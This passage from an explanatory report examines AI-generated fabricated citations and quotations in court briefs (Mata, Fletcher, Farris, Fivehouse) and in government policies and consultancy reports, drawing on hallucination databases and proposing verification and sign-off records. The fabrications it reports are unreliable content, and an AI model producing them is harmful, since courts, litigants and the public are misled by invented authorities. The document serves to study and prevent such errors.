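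In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal judgments. Their filing cited at least six judgments that did not exist, which looking up any of them would have revealed. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records a $5,000 fine and an order to write to every judge named on a fake opinion. The judge punished the lawyers mainly for standing by the cases after others had challenged them.

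The judge attached one of the fake opinions to the ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake opinion's text, with links, and took a few days to replace it with an image, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). During those days, someone searching for its wording could have found it in a trusted database. A checker should therefore confirm which court issued a text, not only that the text appears in a database.

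The errors in more recent cases are often harder to spot. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief to the Fifth Circuit. Most of the quotations were attributed to real judgments, and one came with a citation to the opponent's own brief. The brief also said that an earlier court had reversed a penalty that it had affirmed. Opening the sources would have exposed these errors.

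When asked to explain, the lawyer blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the summaries in the free databases the lawyer had named and found none of the quotations. The lawyer did not acknowledge using AI until the court asked directly, and then said it had only helped to organise the arguments. Six weeks after the lawyer's side won the appeal, the court imposed a $2,500 penalty and said a more candid answer would probably have reduced it.

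In *Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer with a clean 40-year record had a staff member upload the case documents to CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters tool, to produce a first draft. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking its authorities. The draft contained three invented quotations and said that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a sentence increase that it had upheld. The first clue that CoCounsel had been used was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

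This lawyer admitted the error promptly. The court imposed no fine but refused to pay for work on the appeal, removed the lawyer from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. The client, who was appealing a prison sentence, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach.

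In the fourth case, which involves government lawyers, the US Justice Department's ethics office published anonymised findings in November 2026 that two of the department's lawyers had broken conduct rules. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg Law, reports that one summary matches Rudy Renfer, who wrote the government's brief in *Fivehouse*. Renfer testified to accidentally saving another document over a draft, panicking, and using AI to catch up. Renfer did not verify the result. One citation was to page 296 of a judgment that ends on page 295.

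The plaintiff noticed the errors. Renfer first told the court that they were clerical and came from filing an unfinished draft, and did not mention AI until the judge went through the false quotations one by one. Renfer also claimed to have meant to check the text. The court rejected this as a defence because Renfer had chosen to use AI and file the brief, and invented authorities are now a foreseeable result of doing so without checking. The court limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already lost the job. The ethics office called the violations knowing and intentional.

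The second Justice Department lawyer uploaded documents to a publicly available AI program, in breach of a protective order restricting who could see them. The ethics office called this reckless. The upload broke the rules regardless of how good the output was. The ministry's lawyer runs the same risk when uploading a court file that includes test results from named households.

### Preparing for the court's questions

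Before deciding what to do in *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyer to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every cited authority. It also asked who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, how they had checked the citations, and whether the lawyer had used AI in the lower court.

The ministry's lawyer can put together the same file before submitting the brief. For each citation, it would contain a copy of the source with the relevant passage marked, the name of the lawyer who read it, and the date. Checking 15 citations at 15 minutes each takes less than four hours. A qualified lawyer should do the reading, since the Sixth Circuit criticised counsel for leaving the supervision of AI-generated work to "staff".

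Correcting an invented quotation after filing has to include correcting any false statement of law that came with it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented passages but left the false statements of law in the brief.

### Whether courts should require disclosure

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certificate much like Nebraska's. It received 13 public comments, many arguing that lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. Florida's Supreme Court went further by replacing several local courts' "patchwork" of disclosure rules with the single rule on authorities.

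A disclosure rule has some advantages. Signing a certificate makes a lawyer consider whether anyone has checked the text, and it helps the judge and the opponent identify which briefs to examine closely. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, suggests that lawyers may not take the risk seriously until every court makes them declare that they understand it, but expects some to sign and file a bad brief anyway.

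The people most likely to skip the check may also be the least likely to disclose their use of AI. The lawyers in *Fletcher* and *Fivehouse* both failed to mention AI in their first answers to a court order. Others may not realise they have used it. An English prosecutor recently cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The *Guardian*, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understands that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Someone who considers that an ordinary search could honestly sign a certificate that they had not used AI.

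A harmless filing can also violate a disclosure rule. Ropes & Gray describes a case in which a judge let a brief stand because it did not misrepresent the law in substance, but warned that further use of AI without a certificate could lead to sanctions.

Florida's approach seems better for citations because it targets errors regardless of their cause and requires something that anyone with a legal database can verify.

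The case for disclosure is stronger for evidence, because nobody can use a database to check whether a witness statement contains the witness's own words. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case. The officer asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Such a statement might contain no checkable falsehood, so the defence would need to know how the officer produced it.

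### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the most widely cited list of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually false citations. An opponent's accusation alone does not qualify a case for inclusion. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Each case counts once regardless of how many fabricated judgments it involved, so *Mata* is a single entry.

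The list has grown quickly. It had more than 590 cases in November 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Currier (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334, as Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports. Robert also gives quarterly figures for 2026, from which one can work out how many cases are older:

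| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 944 |
| January to March 2026 | 462 |
| April to June 2026 | 435 |
| July to September 2026 | 376 |
| October to 23 November 2026 | 117 |

About 60% of the cases date from 2026, but the numbers fell during the year. At the same pace, the last quarter would end with about 200 cases. In February, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

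Part of the decline may come from delays in adding cases. If the table counts decisions by date, courts had issued about 1,630 by 17 May, but the database then held only 1,455. Charlotin apparently found the other 175 or so later, and will probably find more for the most recent months. Decisions also come well after the filings they concern. In *Fletcher*, about five months passed between the brief and the penalty, so some of the 2026 figures reflect how people used AI in 2025.

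Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves. The UNC Law Library counted 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026. About 60% involved self-represented litigants and 40% involved lawyers. The split was similar in October 2025, when Pfefferkorn found 160 cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers.

Pfefferkorn also found that 90% of the 129 firms and public offices where those lawyers worked were solo practices or firms with 25 lawyers or fewer. Such firms dominate the American profession, so the figure does not show that their lawyers are more careless. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the tool. Of those, 18 named ChatGPT and six named Westlaw's AI tools, the next most common.

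### What the count cannot show

The database cannot be used to estimate how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings exist. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, divides roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the about 955 then in the database, to get one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and errors that nobody caught are missing from the 955.

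The rate that matters to the ministry is the share of AI-assisted cases with a false citation:

r = K / (d × a × N)

K is the number of documented cases, N the number of all cases, a the share in which someone used AI for a filing, and d the share of bad filings that a court catches and writes about. With K = 955 and N = 40 million, two sets of guesses give very different answers:

| AI-assisted cases (a) | Errors caught and reported (d) | Rate (r) |
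|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4% |

The two rates differ a hundredfold, and the database cannot show which is more accurate. It also cannot show whether lawyers make fewer of these errors than people representing themselves, because that would require a and d for each group.

The count also depends on the source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw had attached its own to 797. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in published 2026 judgments from England and Wales, but that search also covered undisclosed AI use and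 other problems with AI tools.

### When nobody knows where a citation came from

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer conceded that the cases did not exist and admitted not checking enough. The lawyer could not explain how they had got into the brief, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court did not determine where the citations came from.

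Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence listed *Smith* among its AI incidents, even though the tracker's published rules exclude judgments that do not establish the origin of a false citation. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI as the system involved, which was in effect a misgrounded citation.

The denial does not prove that AI played no part, either. Even if it is true, the lawyer could have taken the citations from someone else's AI-assisted document. Denials can also be false. Earlier in 2026, in *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck a brief in a divorce case and dismissed the client's appeal over nonexistent and inaccurate citations. The lawyer had denied using AI, although 57 of the 63 citations contained errors, according to *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over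 alleged AI use* (News Channel Nebraska, 2026). *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief* (Jimenez, 2026) reports that the lawyer later admitted using it and that the court suspended them in April.

The 57 errors in 63 citations made AI use a reasonable guess before anyone admitted to it. The two false citations in *Smith* are much weaker evidence. Someone compiling a database has to decide whether to include cases like *Smith*, and the total depends on those decisions.

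The court did not need to settle the question, because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. It removed the two citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

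## Publishing a government policy or rule

When the ministry's lawyer files a brief, the well owner's lawyer has a reason to check its citations, because any false one helps the well owner. Nobody has to check the regulation and memorandum when the ministry publishes them, so laboratories, municipalities and other ministries may rely on both for months before anyone looks up a source.

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page plan for its health workforce, which the consultancy Deloitte wrote for just under 1.6 million Canadian dollars. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a local news outlet reported only in November that some of the studies the plan cited did not exist. Six months is long enough for a government to hire staff and set budgets based on such a plan.

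Many people also handle a government document before it is published. South Africa's draft national AI policy went through drafting, internal review and Cabinet approval before the government published it in April 2026 with at least six invented sources. Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) takes its title from the explanation later given by the minister responsible, Solly Malatsi. If four offices independently checked every reference, and each had a 70% chance of noticing a false one, together they would miss fewer than 1% of the false references, but they would miss all of them if each office assumed that another had checked.

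### When the evidence for a rule does not exist

Many legal systems require a public body to give reasons for the rules it makes. In the United States, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The court decides whether the decision is reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether the policy is wise, and it considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time. If an agency justified a rule with an invented study, its lawyers could not later defend the rule in court by citing a real one.

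In August 2026, a court applied the test to a policy with false citations. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued notices that June inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress had provided $101 million for the programme and reserved three-quarters of the grant money for repeating projects "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS required grantees to teach "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how the body functions when healthy, and cited seven articles in the notices.

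Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations that sued, looked up the articles and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be invented. The other three had not appeared in the journals HHS named, though other journals had published articles with similar titles. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), those articles did not support HHS's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

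Judge Christopher Cooper called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This is an inference from the pattern of errors, not an admission by HHS, which did not immediately respond when Education Week (2026) asked about the ruling. In the *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Cooper barred HHS from applying the policy until a final judgment. He did not restore grants that HHS had already cancelled, because a different court may have to rule on them. All the findings are preliminary.

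The court would probably have ruled against the policy even without the false citations. It also objected that HHS left key terms undefined, ignored evidence against teaching only abstinence, and never explained why every experimental project needed to cover body literacy. In 2025, another judge had struck down an earlier HHS notice on the same programme because it was vague and lacked a reasoned explanation. The later ruling therefore doesn't establish that one invented source makes a rule invalid. If one of three studies supporting yearly well testing turns out to be fake, the other two may be enough. But if the fake study is the only support, a court may strike down a sensible duty because the ministry gave no real reason for it.

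Crosscheck argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the statute demanded proof and HHS had none. HHS itself had noted a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. A model told to "cite the research on body literacy" might therefore have invented some, but nobody has established how HHS wrote the notices. (Crosscheck's article contains a citation error of its own. It credits a sentence about the grants to the D.C. Circuit, but the sentence comes from the Ninth.)

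### Corrections, withdrawals and refunds

Rest of World, a technology news outlet, collected five cases of AI errors in official documents. The table adds a second case from South Africa.

| Document | Errors | Who found them | Was AI use admitted? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | Article One (a civil rights group) and News24 | Yes, after publication | Withdrawn |
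| South Africa's white paper on immigration | 102 of 148 references fake, by News24's count | News24 | The department called the errors apparent AI hallucinations | Reference list withdrawn, text kept |
| White House report on children's health, May 2025 | Nonexistent studies, and wrong conclusions from real ones | *The Washington Post* found signs of ChatGPT in the links | No | Corrected version within hours |
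| Deloitte's review for Australia, July 2025 | Nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a judgment | Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic | Yes, in the revised version | Corrected twice, partly refunded |
| Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | Invented papers, some under real researchers' names | *The Independent*, a local news outlet | Yes, for a few citations | Corrected |
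| Two reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | Researchers at a German university | Yes | Partly corrected |

Looking up a few references would have exposed the worst of these. If 102 of the white paper's 148 references are fake, an official who checked three at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one fake. Six false sources among 67 are harder to catch, because a random check of ten would miss all six 36% of the time.

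Malatsi withdrew the AI policy on 26 April, 16 days after its publication. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him calling unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" for the fake references. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that his department told parliament a month later that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the text, which they had not disclosed during drafting. The department's director-general traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background, but would not confirm that the false ones had come from it.

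If the officials copied the sources from someone else's document, a rule on declaring AI use might not have stopped them.

Replacing the withdrawn draft has also been slow. ITWeb (2026) reports that the formal notice followed on 12 June, with a new draft due in January 2027. *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the date has since slipped to March at the earliest. That is about 11 months after the first draft.

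The immigration white paper had far more fake references, according to News24's count, reported in Bettencourt's *Home Affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research*, yet the government kept its text. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs says in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that the text never cites the references, that someone seems to have generated the list and attached it afterwards, and that the policy itself is unaffected. That may be true, since the measures came out of consultation and work across departments. But without the list, a reader cannot tell which research, if any, supports them.

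Deloitte said in both of its cases that the corrections did not affect its findings. For the Australian review, this is partly believable, because Deloitte was examining an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers, and a finding about a software defect can rest on the software itself. The claim does not hold for a legal point that rests on an invented quotation. In Newfoundland, *The Independent* found that Deloitte had used made-up papers for cost-effectiveness analyses, so the company would have to show which real data give the same result.

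Neither Australian department involved found the errors itself. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which commissioned the review, asked Deloitte for a same-day response after learning of an academic's concerns through a media enquiry. The Department of Finance learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* names Rudge as the academic who identified the hallucinations. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

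The corrected version also needed correcting. The *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, notes that the department replaced that version in February 2026.

Rest of World reports that $290,000 of the $440,000 fee was refunded, but the Greens, citing evidence to the Australian Senate, put the refund at A$97,587, or 22% of the fee. The Senate figure is more credible because $290,000 is roughly the whole fee converted to US dollars.

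The White House gave the weakest reply. Its press secretary called the errors in the children's health report "formatting issues", which might explain a broken link but not a citation to a study that does not exist.

ENISA's revised version corrected only some of the links, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. Consultancies have had similar problems with reports that no government commissioned. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), a summary also written by a model, lists four reports with fabricated citations. Researchers at GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had flagged the citations.

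### Errors that outsiders cannot see

Most of these cases involve false references, largely because anyone can check whether a cited title exists. Readers of the published text have no similar way to detect a false premise in the instructions, a missing policy option or an exemption lost in revision. We therefore cannot conclude from these cases that fabricated citations are the most common or most harmful AI error in government documents.

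People who responded to a consultation are best placed to notice when the ministry's summary leaves out their response. If the ministry publishes the responses next to the summary, a laboratory can see that its warning is missing. The ministry should also be ready for false statements in the responses. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* describes a submission to an Australian parliamentary committee that contained AI-generated falsehoods about a third party. Parliament had to withdraw the submission after putting it online, and a senator questioned whether committee staff had the capacity to check such material.

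### Governments that draft with AI on purpose

Some governments want models to write much more of their law. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI in drafting and amending legislation. The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules", according to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica.

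Drafting a regulation faster can protect people sooner, since families may be drinking contaminated water while the health ministry works on it. A proposed rule is also open to comment before it takes effect, so the public can find mistakes, as it did in South Africa. But Zerzan's argument was mostly about volume. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he told colleagues. "We want good enough."

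ProPublica reports that some of the department's staff were alarmed because its rules affect nearly every part of transport. In a December 2025 demonstration, Gemini produced a draft rule in minutes, but its output often lacked text that the law requires, according to AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026), which summarises ProPublica's reporting. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, criticises the belief that AI can take over "80% to 90%" of the work that legal and policy experts usually do.

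How much time that would save depends on how much of the work is writing. Suppose a rule takes 12 months: three for writing and nine for evidence, consultation and approval. A model that does 85% of the writing saves about two and a half months, or 21% of the total, not counting the time needed to check its work. If an AI error forces the ministry to start again and delays the rule by 11 months, as in South Africa, that delay cancels out the time saved on about four rules.

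If only time mattered, the department could tolerate a fairly high failure rate. But bad rules that nobody catches stay in force and burden the people who have to obey them. "Good enough" may be a reasonable standard for the layout of a reporting form, but it is a poor one for a limit on nitrate in drinking water.

Governments can also use language models to classify consultation responses, and they can measure and publish the model's accuracy. They should publish the number of errors in each direction and the size of the sample, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how far the totals could be off. Suppose a model counts 112 of 200 responses as supporting an exemption for livestock wells, and officials who classify a random sample of responses by hand agree with it 90% of the time. At that rate, about 20 of the 200 classifications are wrong. If the errors run equally in both directions,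 the true total is still about 112. If they all count opponents as supporters, the true total is about 92, which is less than half.

Most official safeguards so far rely on disclosure. Australian policy requires each agency to appoint officials accountable for AI and to publish a statement on how it uses AI (Department of Home Affairs, *AI Transparency Statement*, 2025). The statement covers a whole department, so someone affected by a rule can't learn from it who wrote the penalty section. Newfoundland and Labrador now requires bidders for government contracts to disclose "all intended uses" of AI, and reserves the right to assess the risks before or after awarding a contract. That disclosure gives officials a reason to ask questions, but someone still has to check the document's sources.

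Malatsi told South Africa's parliament that using AI was not wrong in itself, and that institutions should build systems to check what staff submit rather than rely on staff to disclose their use of AI. His department plans rules on disclosure, validation and accountability. It has also appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the new draft's evidence and references, though the department will write the text. The Department of Home Affairs is adding AI checks and declarations to its approval process. It has also hired a law firm to review every policy document the department has produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

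### The sign-off record

The health ministry can avoid such a search through old files by keeping a record as it drafts. For each provision, the record should name the source, the person who read it and whoever wrote the wording. After the Chilean document, it should also show how the source reached the team. Four entries might look like this:

| Provision | Support in the memorandum | How the source reached the team | Who read it | Who wrote the wording |
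|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners test every 12 months | Groundwater study, page 14 | Librarian's search | K. Lind, hydrologist, 4 May | Model, revised by a lawyer |
| Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before entering a garden | Parent statute, section 15 | Official website | R. Osei, lawyer, 6 May | Lawyer |
| Fines of up to 2,000 euros | Parent statute, penalty section | Official website | R. Osei, lawyer, 6 May | Model, unchanged |
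| Laboratories report results within 10 days | "Laboratories have enough capacity" | Model's summary of the consultation | Nobody | Model |

The fourth column of the record has to name people, because an entry like "legal department" would let everyone assume that a colleague had read the statute. Whoever prepares the minister's papers can pick five entries and ask each named reader for the marked copy of the source, which makes it harder to fill in the column without doing the reading.

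Reviewers can use the label "Model, unchanged" to decide where to look first for stock phrases, foreign rules and altered terms, but it does not count against a provision. The ministry should also keep the instruction that produced each model-drafted passage, since a false premise may be visible only there.

The last item is the version. Suppose the minister approves version 23, which the lawyers have finished checking, but an official then asks the model for one more tidy-up and the ministry publishes version 24. To prevent this, the record can include a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that almost certainly changes if even one character does. Before publication, an official recalculates the code from the file going online and compares it with the code for the version the minister approved.

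The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global association of parliaments, reports that parliaments are beginning to scrutinise how governments use AI. If a committee asks how a sentence got into a regulation, the ministry should be able to answer from its records the same day. South Africa's department was still investigating a month after it withdrew its policy.

The record is also useful before the minister signs, because the team can see from it that nobody has read the source for the 10-day deadline and the regulation is not ready. When Lind opens the laboratories' responses, she finds that page 412 contradicts the model's summary, so the team has to change the deadline or find more laboratories.
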